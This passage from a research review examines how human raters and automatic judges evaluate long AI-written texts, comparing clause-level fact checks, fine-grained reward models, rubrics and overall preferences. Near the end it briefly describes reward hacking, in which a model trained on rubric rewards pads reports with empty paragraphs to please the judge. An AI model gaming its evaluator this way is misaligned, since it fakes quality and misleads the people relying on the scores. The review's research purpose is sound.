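Judging every clause is slow, and in the planted-error test it took a median of about 40 seconds per clause. Krishna and colleagues therefore calculated what the scores would have been if each rater had marked only a random half of the clauses. These scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, which means the two sets put about 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries in the same order.

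Part of this correlation is automatic, because the full scores include the half that was sampled. The spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% expected from halving the number of clauses if mistakes are independent. On PubMed, marking 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a larger spread than a single overall score.

Checking only a sample of clauses works less well when errors are rare. If a summary has one false clause, three raters who each mark an independently chosen random half of the clauses will all skip it one time in eight. This could be acceptable for comparing systems, but not for deciding whether a particular medical summary is safe to use.

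### Qualities that don't divide into sentences

In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the advice from *LongEval* on medical answers. They hired six physicians to judge 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written to patients' questions. Each answer went to three physicians, who judged it once as a whole and once by rating up to six of its sentences, in an order that varied between answers. *LongEval* had not had the same people judge the same answers by both methods.

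The physicians rated whether the answer was correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks. The table gives two values of kappa for the sentence ratings because the researchers combined them in two ways.

| Quality | Kappa, whole answer | Kappa, sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

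With sentence ratings, agreement on correctness rose, but agreement on relevance fell by more than half. A physician can often tell whether a sentence about a drug is true without reading the rest of the answer, but its relevance depends on what the patient asked and what the answer has already covered. Warnings are even harder to judge this way, because the problem may be that the answer left one out. The physicians said that rating sentences let them be more accurate but was more difficult where context mattered.

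The rise in agreement on correctness may be smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of options, not from how often raters choose each one, so with two options it is always 50%. The annotators mentioned earlier who accepted almost everything would score 0.85 on Randolph's kappa, although their ordinary kappa was close to zero. If most sentences in these medical answers were correct, physicians could reach 0.90 without finding the same errors.

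Rating individual sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for overall ratings. Scores based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores based on all six, although the three were again part of the full set. The answers averaged 106 to 170 tokens, so six sentences covered most of a typical answer but would cover very little of a research report.

### Experts who check single claims

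Research reports also contain claims that are hard to check one at a time. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to judge claims in AI-written reports. The specialists had published in the relevant fields, proposed the research questions, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others. Four-fifths of these contained an error the researchers had added, such as a misattributed citation or an overly general conclusion. The rest were narrow claims that a cited source supported.

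The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. If scoring depended only on whether they accepted or rejected a claim, they must have missed between 24% and 49% of the planted errors, and the 24% figure would mean that they also rejected every sound claim. They knew the reports contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. Checking a single claim can require finding several papers, and splitting the report into sentences does not shorten that search.

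The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence that models had found. Over four rounds, increasingly capable models challenged the current labels and the specialists decided each dispute. Accuracy reached 90.9% by the end. This fits the finding that showing people possible errors helps them catch problems in story summaries.

But the test gives little penalty for believing too many objections, since someone who rejected every hidden claim would score 80%. Rejecting everything can't fully explain the final 90.9%, which requires getting at least 54% of the sound claims right. In a real report where most claims are sound, accepting mistaken objections would do more harm.

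Hidden claims are useful here because, as Huang and colleagues note, finding several people with the right knowledge for each report is rarely practical.

### A biography divided into claims

Even a sentence or clause can be partly true, so Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, divided text further into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. An output's FActScore is the share of these statements that a chosen source supports. For biographies, they used Wikipedia as the source.

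One of the paper's examples is a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England. It can be divided like this:

| Sentence | Claims |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mary was queen of England. She was queen of Ireland. Her reign began in July 1553. It lasted until her death. |
| 2 | Her father was Henry VIII. Her mother was Catherine of Aragon. Catherine was Henry's first wife. |
| 3 | Henry annulled the marriage. Mary's status was then in doubt. She lost her place in the line of succession. |
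| 4 | Edward VI was her half-brother. He succeeded Henry. This happened in 1547. Mary was officially illegitimate. |

The biography of Mary scores 100% if Wikipedia supports all 14 of its claims, even though it stops before the most important part of the story, how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Min and colleagues use this example to show that their score measures precision (the share of the text's claims that are supported) but not recall (how much of the important information the text includes). A model can therefore raise its score by writing less or leaving out anything doubtful.

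The score also depends on how someone divides the text into claims. In another example, a sentence says Ylona Garcia appeared in three television programs, but Wikipedia supports only one of the appearances. The annotators split the sentence into eight claims, including that one program is a television show and what its initials stand for. Four are supported, two are unsupported, and two are irrelevant because they only describe the programs from the unsupported claims. Irrelevant claims count against the score, so the sentence gets 50%. If the annotators had listed only the three appearances, the sentence would have scored 33%.

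Min and colleagues had freelancers with fact-checking experience label biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These are 2023 systems, and current ones would need new tests. Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start, so anyone who checks only part of a text should pick the part at random.

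Two freelancers labeled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. The researchers attributed only 21% of the disagreements they examined to plain mistakes. Most of the others involved claims open to interpretation, such as whether Chadwick Boseman was a producer, given that he produced a single music video. Short claims are easier to judge than whole texts, but some remain debatable no matter how finely the text is divided.

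### Errors that matter more than others

FActScore and the clause averages in *LongEval* give every piece the same weight. If the Mary biography had the wrong year for Edward's accession, it would score 13 out of 14, or 93%. It would get the same score if it named the wrong father, although that error would undermine most of what follows. Adding 14 minor but true details to the version with the wrong father would raise its score to 27 out of 28, or 96%.

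A weighted average would reflect importance better. With a weight of $w_i$ for each claim, the score becomes

$$\frac{\sum w_i F_i}{\sum w_i}$$

In a 20-clause summary of a drug trial, the clause giving the dose might have a weight of 10 and every other clause a weight of 1. Getting the dose wrong would then lower the score to 19/29, or 66%, while getting a hospital's name wrong would lower it only to 28/29, or 97%. With equal weights, either error would lower the score to 95%.

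The difficulty is choosing the weights. Krishna and colleagues mention a method that gives more weight to points that several human summaries include, but those summaries aren't always available. They also note that importance varies between fields and between readers. A patient and a statistician might weigh the same clauses differently. Judging in parts therefore still requires combining different qualities into one number, but it does so with a formula that other people can see and dispute, rather than in each rater's head.

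### Separate rewards for separate errors

The same choices arise when developers train on detailed feedback. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had raters mark three kinds of error in short answers to factual questions. The raters saw the passages the answers were supposed to be based on. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error.

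| Kind of error | Unit that the reward model judges | Agreement between two raters | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9%, choosing between two answers |

The agreement figures do not correct for chance. Raters marked about 75% of answers as incomplete, so two raters would agree on completeness about 62.5% of the time by chance. The 85% agreement is therefore a kappa of about 0.6. The raters rarely marked exactly the same words, so the researchers used sentences and parts of sentences as units.

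The reward model for relevance gives each part of a sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The model for facts does the same for each sentence. The model for completeness gives the entire answer one number. The total is

$$0.3\sum R_{\text{relevance}} + 0.5\sum R_{\text{facts}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{completeness}}$$

minus the usual penalty for moving far from the model's original behavior. Each reward arrives at the end of the text that earned it, so the training process can connect it with that text.

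The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. An answer first claims, wrongly, that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts. The second gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the answer as a whole gets +0.3 for completeness. The total is 0.9, and correcting the first sentence would raise it to 1.9.

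### What improved over a single preference

Wu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLHF, which used one reward model trained on pairwise preferences from the same group of raters. People then judged both trained models' answers to 200 new questions. The model trained with separate rewards made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

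The advantage in overall quality was less clear. Raters preferred the answers from the model trained with separate rewards 30.5% of the time and those from ordinary RLHF 24.5% of the time, and called 45% ties. That is 61 wins against 49, a difference that could easily be chance. The gains were clearer when raters marked errors, which is not surprising because they marked the same kinds of error that the separate rewards had targeted.

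The single reward model was also a weak baseline. It predicted which of two answers people preferred 57.2% of the time, little better than chance. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs, and Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous. But the researchers constructed the completeness pairs automatically from the raters' corrected versions instead of having people compare two answers. This may have made the pairs more regular and easier to predict.

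Another experiment in the paper separates the benefit of locating errors from the benefit of naming them. The researchers trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, with an existing toxicity detector as the reward. One version got a single reward at the end of each text, while the other got a reward after every sentence, equal to the change in toxicity since the previous sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the rewards differed only in timing. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the researchers tuned some other training settings separately for each version. Even so, this is fairly direct evidence that telling a model where a problem lies helps it learn.

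The three rewards for answering questions conflicted with one another. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer and copied long stretches of the source passages. When they removed the reward for facts, the model answered directly but often invented the answer. They chose the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 because all three rewards then increased during training. They did not base the weights on readers' reports of how much they valued each quality. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers shorter, less complete and less factual.

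Detailed feedback and preferences each took raters about six minutes per question. In that time, a rater either marked errors in one answer or compared four answers in all six possible pairs. The detailed marks covered fewer answers but gave more information about each one.

### Highlights and rewrites

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether people's marks could help a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B, write longer answers. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in pairs of the model's answers, gave reasons, and chose the better answer. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a training pair in which the later version counted as better.

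People compared outputs from the resulting models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against its full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each rewriting step as a separate pair | 1634 |

From the gap between 1634 and 1465, we would expect people to prefer the model trained on rewriting steps about 73% of the time. The estimate of the gap is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 247 points, because it rests on 263 comparisons spread across seven models. The 22-point advantage over full rewrites could be chance, so there is no good evidence that dividing the improvement into steps helped.

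Highlighting took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they highlighted and 419 seconds when they only chose the better one. Either way, they had to read both answers and the source document, which probably took most of the time.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the highlights. The model trained on ordinary choices learned from two original answers, while the better models learned from rewritten text. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test having the model criticize and rewrite its own answers without human marks. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from rewriting and not from detailed human judgment. The study also used a small model and only 277 annotated answers, so its results may not apply to the strongest current models.

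Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on exactly what to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that different highlights don't necessarily show disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault, and annotators might have accepted each other's highlights if asked. This is plausible, since the proofreaders of book summaries confirmed most of one another's marks. But when annotators can leave faults unmarked, the absence of a highlight is weak evidence that a passage is good.

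### Agreement on the error but not on its kind

Feedback by category requires raters to decide what is wrong as well as where. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied this with mathematics problems in eleven languages. Native speakers and an AI inspector, Claude Sonnet 5, judged 179 solutions by language models. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was right (kappa 0.932). When it was wrong, they also judged whether the model had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it, and their agreement on this was only slightly above chance (kappa 0.093).

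People agreed with each other better than the AI model had agreed with them. A second native speaker of each language also judged the wrong answers, and the two groups had a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 cases where both gave a definite verdict. Beesetty then gave the same AI model the instructions that people had received, which included a narrower definition and an example. Its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases where it gave a definite verdict, so most of the disagreement came from the instructions. People may have agreed partly because they had all seen the same example, and a different example might have led them to different verdicts.

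Overlap between categories is harder to fix with better instructions. The original inspector found evidence of more than one kind of error in half of the failures. A program assigned each failure to the first category that matched. The same judgments put anywhere from 26% to 76% of failures in the category for dropped or misused details, depending on the order in which the program tried the categories.

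Wu and colleagues similarly told raters to mark a passage that was both irrelevant and false only as irrelevant. In their data, 76% of the marked passages were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% had factual errors, but the rule makes factual errors look rarer than they were. They partly allowed for this by not using irrelevant sentences as examples of accurate ones when they trained the reward model for facts. Raters could instead mark every kind of error that applies, but developers would then have to decide whether a sentence that is both false and irrelevant should lose twice as much reward as one that is only false.

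## Overall preferences against separate criteria for reports and professional documents

Most of the detailed feedback described so far concerned texts of at most a few hundred words. A research report or legal memo is usually longer, and some of its strengths, such as thorough coverage or sound judgment, don't belong to any single clause. Raters can instead judge the whole document on several criteria and combine the results. Two studies from 2026 compared this approach with overall preferences, one on computer science research reports and the other on legal documents.

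### Five experts and six research systems

Hwang and colleagues recruited five experts through Upwork, four in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 questions from real users, experts read reports by three of six systems and ranked them with gold, silver and bronze medals. They could award ties and were told to follow their own preferences. Each question gives three pairwise comparisons, or 600 in all, and two experts judged each comparison.

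The experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs. A pair counted as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. If all three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and kappa would be only about 0.3.

The paper reports that agreement rises to 82.9% if pairs where one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner earn half credit. But the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit could add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit would give 82.9% if exactly one expert declared a tie on 27.9% of pairs. The experts would then have chosen opposite winners on 17.1%, and half credit would give about 69%. If that is what happened, most disagreements were about whether one report was better at all, rather than which one.

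Agreement also depended heavily on which systems the experts were comparing.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and an automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Two of clearly different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same five people look much more reliable in the last row than in the first. Agreement was 68% to 84% in some other tests of research systems, but those tests compared only three or four systems and may have treated ties differently, so their raters were not necessarily better.

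### Averages by system and single reports

The automatic score in the table comes from ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues set out to check. A language model rates four qualities of each report:

- coverage, the share of necessary points that the report includes
- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
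- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The overall score is the average of the four scores. Hwang and colleagues treated two scores as tied if they differed by less than a cutoff, which they chose so that the automatic score produced about as many ties as the experts did.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the automatic score and the experts' preferences was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for results averaged by system. On comparisons where the two experts had agreed, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.60.

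Averaging can raise a correlation even if nobody gets better at judging a report. Suppose the expert and the automatic score both respond to how good a system is, but each also makes errors of its own on every report. Let $V_s$ be the variance in quality between systems, and $V_e$ the variance of each judge's errors. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of averages over $n$ reports per system is

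$$\frac{V_s}{V_s + V_e/n}$$

If $V_e$ is three times $V_s$, the correlation is 0.25 for single reports, 0.77 for averages of 10 reports, and 0.97 for averages of 100. A developer could then rely on the automatic score to choose between systems by averaging over many reports, but a reader could not rely on it to decide whether to trust a single report.

Each system in the study had about 100 reports, so this simple model predicts a much higher correlation than 0.40, even allowing for the difference between an ordinary correlation and a rank correlation. The actual correlation was probably lower because some disagreements were about systems, not just single reports. The automatic score ranked one system, Elicit, second of six, while the experts ranked it fifth. Averaging more reports would not remove a disagreement like this. Without Elicit, the correlation by system rose to 0.70. Hwang and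 colleagues suspect that converting all the reports to a common format made Elicit's reports worse.

The study is still weak evidence that averaging helped, because it covered only six systems. Swapping two adjacent systems in one ranking changes the rank correlation by 0.13, almost as much as the difference between 0.25 and 0.40. The 0.70 is probably too high, because the researchers left out Elicit after seeing that it caused disagreement. The tests of illustrated research reports described earlier give clearer evidence of the same pattern.

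### Rating relevance, coverage and citations separately

Hwang and colleagues then asked experts to assess three reports in more detail before ranking them. Experts ticked irrelevant passages as they read and rated on a 5-point scale whether the report covered everything they expected. They also picked five to eight central claims and checked whether the citations supported them. The whole process took 90 minutes for each set of three reports, compared with 45 to 50 minutes for ranking alone.

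The researchers did this once with questions near the experts' fields and once with questions on topics the experts knew very well. The table shows how often the automatic score agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their separate rating of the quality it measures.

| Automatic score for | Near-expert, overall preference | Near-expert, separate rating | Deep expert, overall preference | Deep expert, separate rating |
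|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Agreement rose most for coverage. This is expected, because an automatic coverage score should match a coverage rating better than it matches a preference that also depends on other qualities. An overall preference is therefore the wrong comparison for checking whether the automatic score measures coverage.

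The gain was in agreement between people and the automatic score. The study gives no evidence that people agreed more with one another, because only one expert judged each question in these experiments. The average of the four ratings matched the automatic average only slightly better than the overall preference did (66.7% against 65.0%, and 58.7% against 57.3%). Spending about 40 extra minutes showed where the expert and the automatic score disagreed, but did little to reduce their disagreement about which report was better.

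The citation ratings improved less, partly because the expert and the language model often checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the language model had also judged. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported the claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation did. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the language model judged the claim fully supported and the researcher did not. The researchers may have been right to be stricter, but no one independently checked which judgments were correct.

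### Near and deep expertise

The four computer scientists each chose five near-expert questions from the benchmark, within their expertise where possible and otherwise close to it. Each of the five experts also wrote five deep-expert questions, ideally related to their research. The automatic score matched experts' overall preferences more often on near-expert questions (65.0%) than on deep-expert ones (57.3%), and the gap in rank correlation was larger (0.50 against 0.25). Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model judges more like a general researcher than like a specialist.

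This is plausible, but the comparison is too small to establish it. With 60 pairs in one group and 75 in the other, the difference of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points. The questions also differed, and only the deep-expert experiment included the mathematician and replaced Elicit with a different system. On relevance, the automatic score agreed more with the deep experts.

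A follow-up on relevance gives better evidence that expertise matters. The researchers showed experts 151 passages where they had disagreed with the language model, along with any reasons it had given. Experts could keep their own verdict, switch, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts kept their verdicts about equally often (15% to 17% of the time), but near-experts switched more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. Near-experts may have learned something from the model's reasons or been easier to persuade.

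Hwang and colleagues also compared each expert's preferences with that expert's ratings. One expert tended to prefer reports with high relevance and coverage, while another put more weight on citation recall and relevance. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement between experts to such differences in what experts value. But each expert rated reports for at most ten questions, so some of these patterns could be due to chance. Missed errors could also explain some of the disagreement, as with the physics and biology experts who judged shorter answers.

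### Legal documents written to three standards

There was no outside standard for which research report was better. *JudgmentBench* tried to create such a standard with 30 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks included drafting arguments against a brief and finding the contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 documents per task at each of three levels. Its instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

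This gives an intended order of quality, but it doesn't guarantee that every "excellent" document was better. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating the differences and found this one realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent documents to good ones 69 times out of 100, and good ones to intermediate ones 67 times. The researchers could have made the differences clearer, but thought this might make the comparisons trivially easy.

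Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the documents. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. Legal experts had written the rubrics, which had 2 to 26 criteria and deducted points for faults such as invented material.

| Result | Overall preferences | Rubric scores |
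|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooled by task | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Tasks where pooled judgments put excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row counts equal rubric scores as half right. The 12.7-point difference in that row has a confidence interval of about 7 to 19 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Rubric scores did little better than guessing.

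The second row overstates how well a single lawyer did because it pools about 17 preferences for each task and pair of levels. If each lawyer independently picks the intended document 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. Pooling helped much less with the rubrics, because averaging many scores can't show a difference that the criteria don't measure.

These results don't show that lawyers agreed more when they gave preferences. Because there were 50 versions, two lawyers compared the same pair of documents only three times. Two lawyers scored the same document on the rubric 206 times, with moderate agreement (0.442). When two lawyers compared different documents from the same two levels, they favored the same level 55.3% of the time, about what we would expect if each independently matched the intended order 66.9% of the time.

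More experienced lawyers were not better at picking the intended document. Those with 4 to 7 years' experience picked it 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had only seven members, so this may not generalize. If the difference is real, the most experienced lawyers may have been worse judges, or they may have had a different idea of good legal work from the one in the prompt.

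### Reversing which document was longer

The better document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A lawyer who always chose the longer document would therefore have matched the intended order in almost every pair without reading either document.

The lawyers compared documents quickly, which makes this more of a concern. In half of the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. Reading 595 words takes about two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, which is longer than the median comparison took. Lawyers saw each document in two comparisons and may have read it properly only once, but many probably skimmed. The researchers acknowledge that lawyers may have saved time partly by taking shortcuts, such as favoring longer documents.

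To examine this, they invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had already seen, with the length difference reversed. They kept the excellent document and had the model write a new, longer version of the lower-quality one. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 750, the new intermediate version would have about 2,250. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these judgments.

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent preferred, original lengths | Excellent preferred, lengths reversed |
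|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers split the original preference into two parts. Let $L$ be the advantage associated with being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else. If the reversal changes only the direction of the length advantage, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

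This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length is associated with about 66% of the original advantage over chance, although the confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

The paper warns that this does not measure length bias. Rewriting the lower-quality document may have changed its quality as well as its length. If the model used the extra words to address another legal risk, a lawyer could have good reason to prefer the new version. If it added padding, the new version might be worse than the original, and the experiment would understate how much lawyers like length for its own sake.

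With the effect of length removed in this way, lawyers would prefer the excellent document about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures cover different pairs. The lawyers did not score the lengthened documents with rubrics, so we don't know whether rubric scores would have changed as much. Preferences may therefore have done much better than rubrics in the main experiment partly because length affects them more.

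All eight automatic judges in the study also recovered the intended order better by comparing documents than by using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, matched it 89% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. This result doesn't settle the question either, because automatic judges can also favor longer documents.

### Automatic judges of essays and instructions

Other evidence on separate criteria is mixed. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges' scores with existing human scores for student essays and for language models' responses to instructions. Some rubrics asked for one overall score, and others, called analytic rubrics, asked for a separate score on each criterion. The table shows the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's scores of the same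 kind.

| Material | One overall score | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays, first task | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Student essays, second task | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Student essays, third task | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Following instructions | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Separate criteria mostly helped on the first essay task and lowered the correlation on the others. Huynh and colleagues suggest this was because the first task's overall scoring instructions were especially complicated. Adding three scored examples and more context usually improved the separate essay scores, and some then had a higher correlation than the overall score. The overall essay rubrics already included at least ten examples, so part of the original gap may have come from the difference in examples rather than from splitting the judgment.

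The figures for separate criteria come from asking GPT-4o about one criterion at a time. When it received all the yes-or-no questions about an instruction together, it answered yes too often, and the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.17. These results concern automatic judges, so they don't show whether people judge better with one scale or several.

### Why people can agree more on a total

Human graders of student writing sometimes agree more on a total score than on the criteria behind it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine, each scored by two to five trained raters. In all four economics tasks, agreement on the total was at least as high as on any of the criteria. For a question about using personalized nudges to save energy, the total had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65,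 while the six criteria ranged from 0.04 to 0.65 and averaged 0.31.

The paper takes this as a sign that raters agree more on a holistic assessment. But the total was a computed average, and nobody asked the raters for a single overall judgment. Averaging can produce higher agreement by itself, as it did with clause-level scores. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ equally reliable ratings from the reliability $r$ of one:

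$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With six criteria and $r = 0.31$, the formula predicts an agreement of 0.73 on the total, a little more than the actual 0.65. It assumes that the criteria measure much the same thing and that a rater's errors on them are independent. Neither is exactly true here, but the estimate shows that the raters did not need a shared overall impression to agree more on the total than on single criteria.

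In medicine, raters agreed more on 23 of the 64 criteria than on the total for the same task. Most of these criteria were about whether an answer mentioned something specific, such as a diagnosis or treatment. People can agree very well on a separate criterion when they can easily find what it covers in the text.

### Missing criteria, poor weights and vague items

A rubric can only reward what it lists. *JudgmentBench* examined 84 items from five of its legal rubrics and found that 67 matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but these mostly concerned completeness. A document with better judgment or more careful reasoning could earn few extra points for it. The essay rubrics in Huynh and colleagues' study also left out qualities that mattered in the overall rating. The overall instructions asked raters to consider the writer's awareness of the audience and ignore conventions such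 as spelling, while the separate criteria omitted audience awareness and included conventions. As a result, the two rubrics rewarded different essays.

It isn't clear whether experts or models write more complete rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on rubrics, reports that replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones raised automatic judges' accuracy by about 27% in a test called RubricBench. The model-written criteria tended to focus on surface features such as format and length, and to miss unstated requirements such as whether a task was feasible. In Hwang and colleagues' study, however, experts ranked three rubrics for the same research question and usually preferred one that a model had built by pooling points from several reports. It won 70% of its comparisons, while the human-written rubrics won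 28%. The experts judged how complete and usable the rubrics looked, not whether they led to better scores.

Poor weights can hide differences that a rubric does detect. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4 used the legal rubrics in the following way:

| Intended level | Average points earned | Average points deducted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
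| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The automatic judge gave better documents more points but also deducted more from them, so the excellent ones had the lowest net score. It may have deducted more because longer documents gave it more to find fault with. Removing deductions raised the share of tasks in which excellent documents outscored intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. This explanation does not apply to the lawyers' scores, where removing deductions raised the same share only from 57% to 63%.

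The lawyers' scores had a different weakness, which was that most criteria did not distinguish excellent documents from intermediate ones. On a single criterion, the two received the same number of points about 75% of the time. The excellent document got more points 14% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. For example, if a criterion is whether a memo identifies the filing deadline, a memo that only names the date would get the same full marks as one that also explains what happens if the client misses it.

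A vague criterion makes raters disagree even when they have read the text carefully. For the question about nudges, Baumartz and colleagues found almost no agreement beyond chance (0.04) on whether a student's answer reached a clear conclusion. The raters apparently had different ideas of what counted as a conclusion, and one rater accounted for much of the disagreement. Agreement on the same criterion ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 for the other three economics tasks, so the wording was not the only problem. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rephrasing a criterion can also change automatic judges' verdicts.

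Rubric writers can fix some of these problems by adding missing criteria, testing the weights against experts' preferences, and giving examples of answers that just meet and just miss each standard. But no fixed list will cover every good argument that could appear in an open-ended report.

*CompareDR* combines separate scoring with paired comparison, using each where it seems to fit best. Its automatic judge scores each research report separately on whether it meets the task's requirements, but compares reports in pairs on reasoning and on how well they combine findings. It matched people's overall preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86%. The researchers also made controlled changes to reports and had people confirm 119 of them. The combined method recognized the resulting changes in quality better than separate scoring alone, scoring 64.2% against 37.8% on macro-F1, a measure that balances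 performance across better, worse and equal versions. These results measure how well an automatic judge imitates people, so they don't show whether people would judge more reliably this way.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no single correct answer. An expert or another model writes criteria for a prompt, the model being trained writes several responses, and an automatic judge marks each response against the criteria. A program combines the marks into a reward, usually as a weighted average. Unlike an overall preference, the marks show which criteria a response failed.

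The model can learn to satisfy the judge without doing what the criterion was meant to encourage. If a criterion rewards reports for discussing their limitations, the model may add the same empty paragraph about limitations to every report. According to Chen and colleagues, AdvancedIF, a 2025 system for training models to follow complicated instructions, replaced a general-purpose judge with a checker trained on human labels. This makes it harder for the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

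Human labels of this kind help ensure that the marks are correct, but not that the rubric covers what readers care about. To check coverage, developers need to compare rubric scores with people's preferences between complete outputs. Lv and colleagues used preferences between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics.

Even accurate marks may become less useful as the model improves. If every response meets every criterion, they all get the same reward, so the model can't learn from the differences between them. Chen and colleagues describe several systems that revise their rubrics during training for this reason. One of them, DR Tulu, trains models to write research reports and adds criteria when it detects that the model has begun to exploit the old ones.
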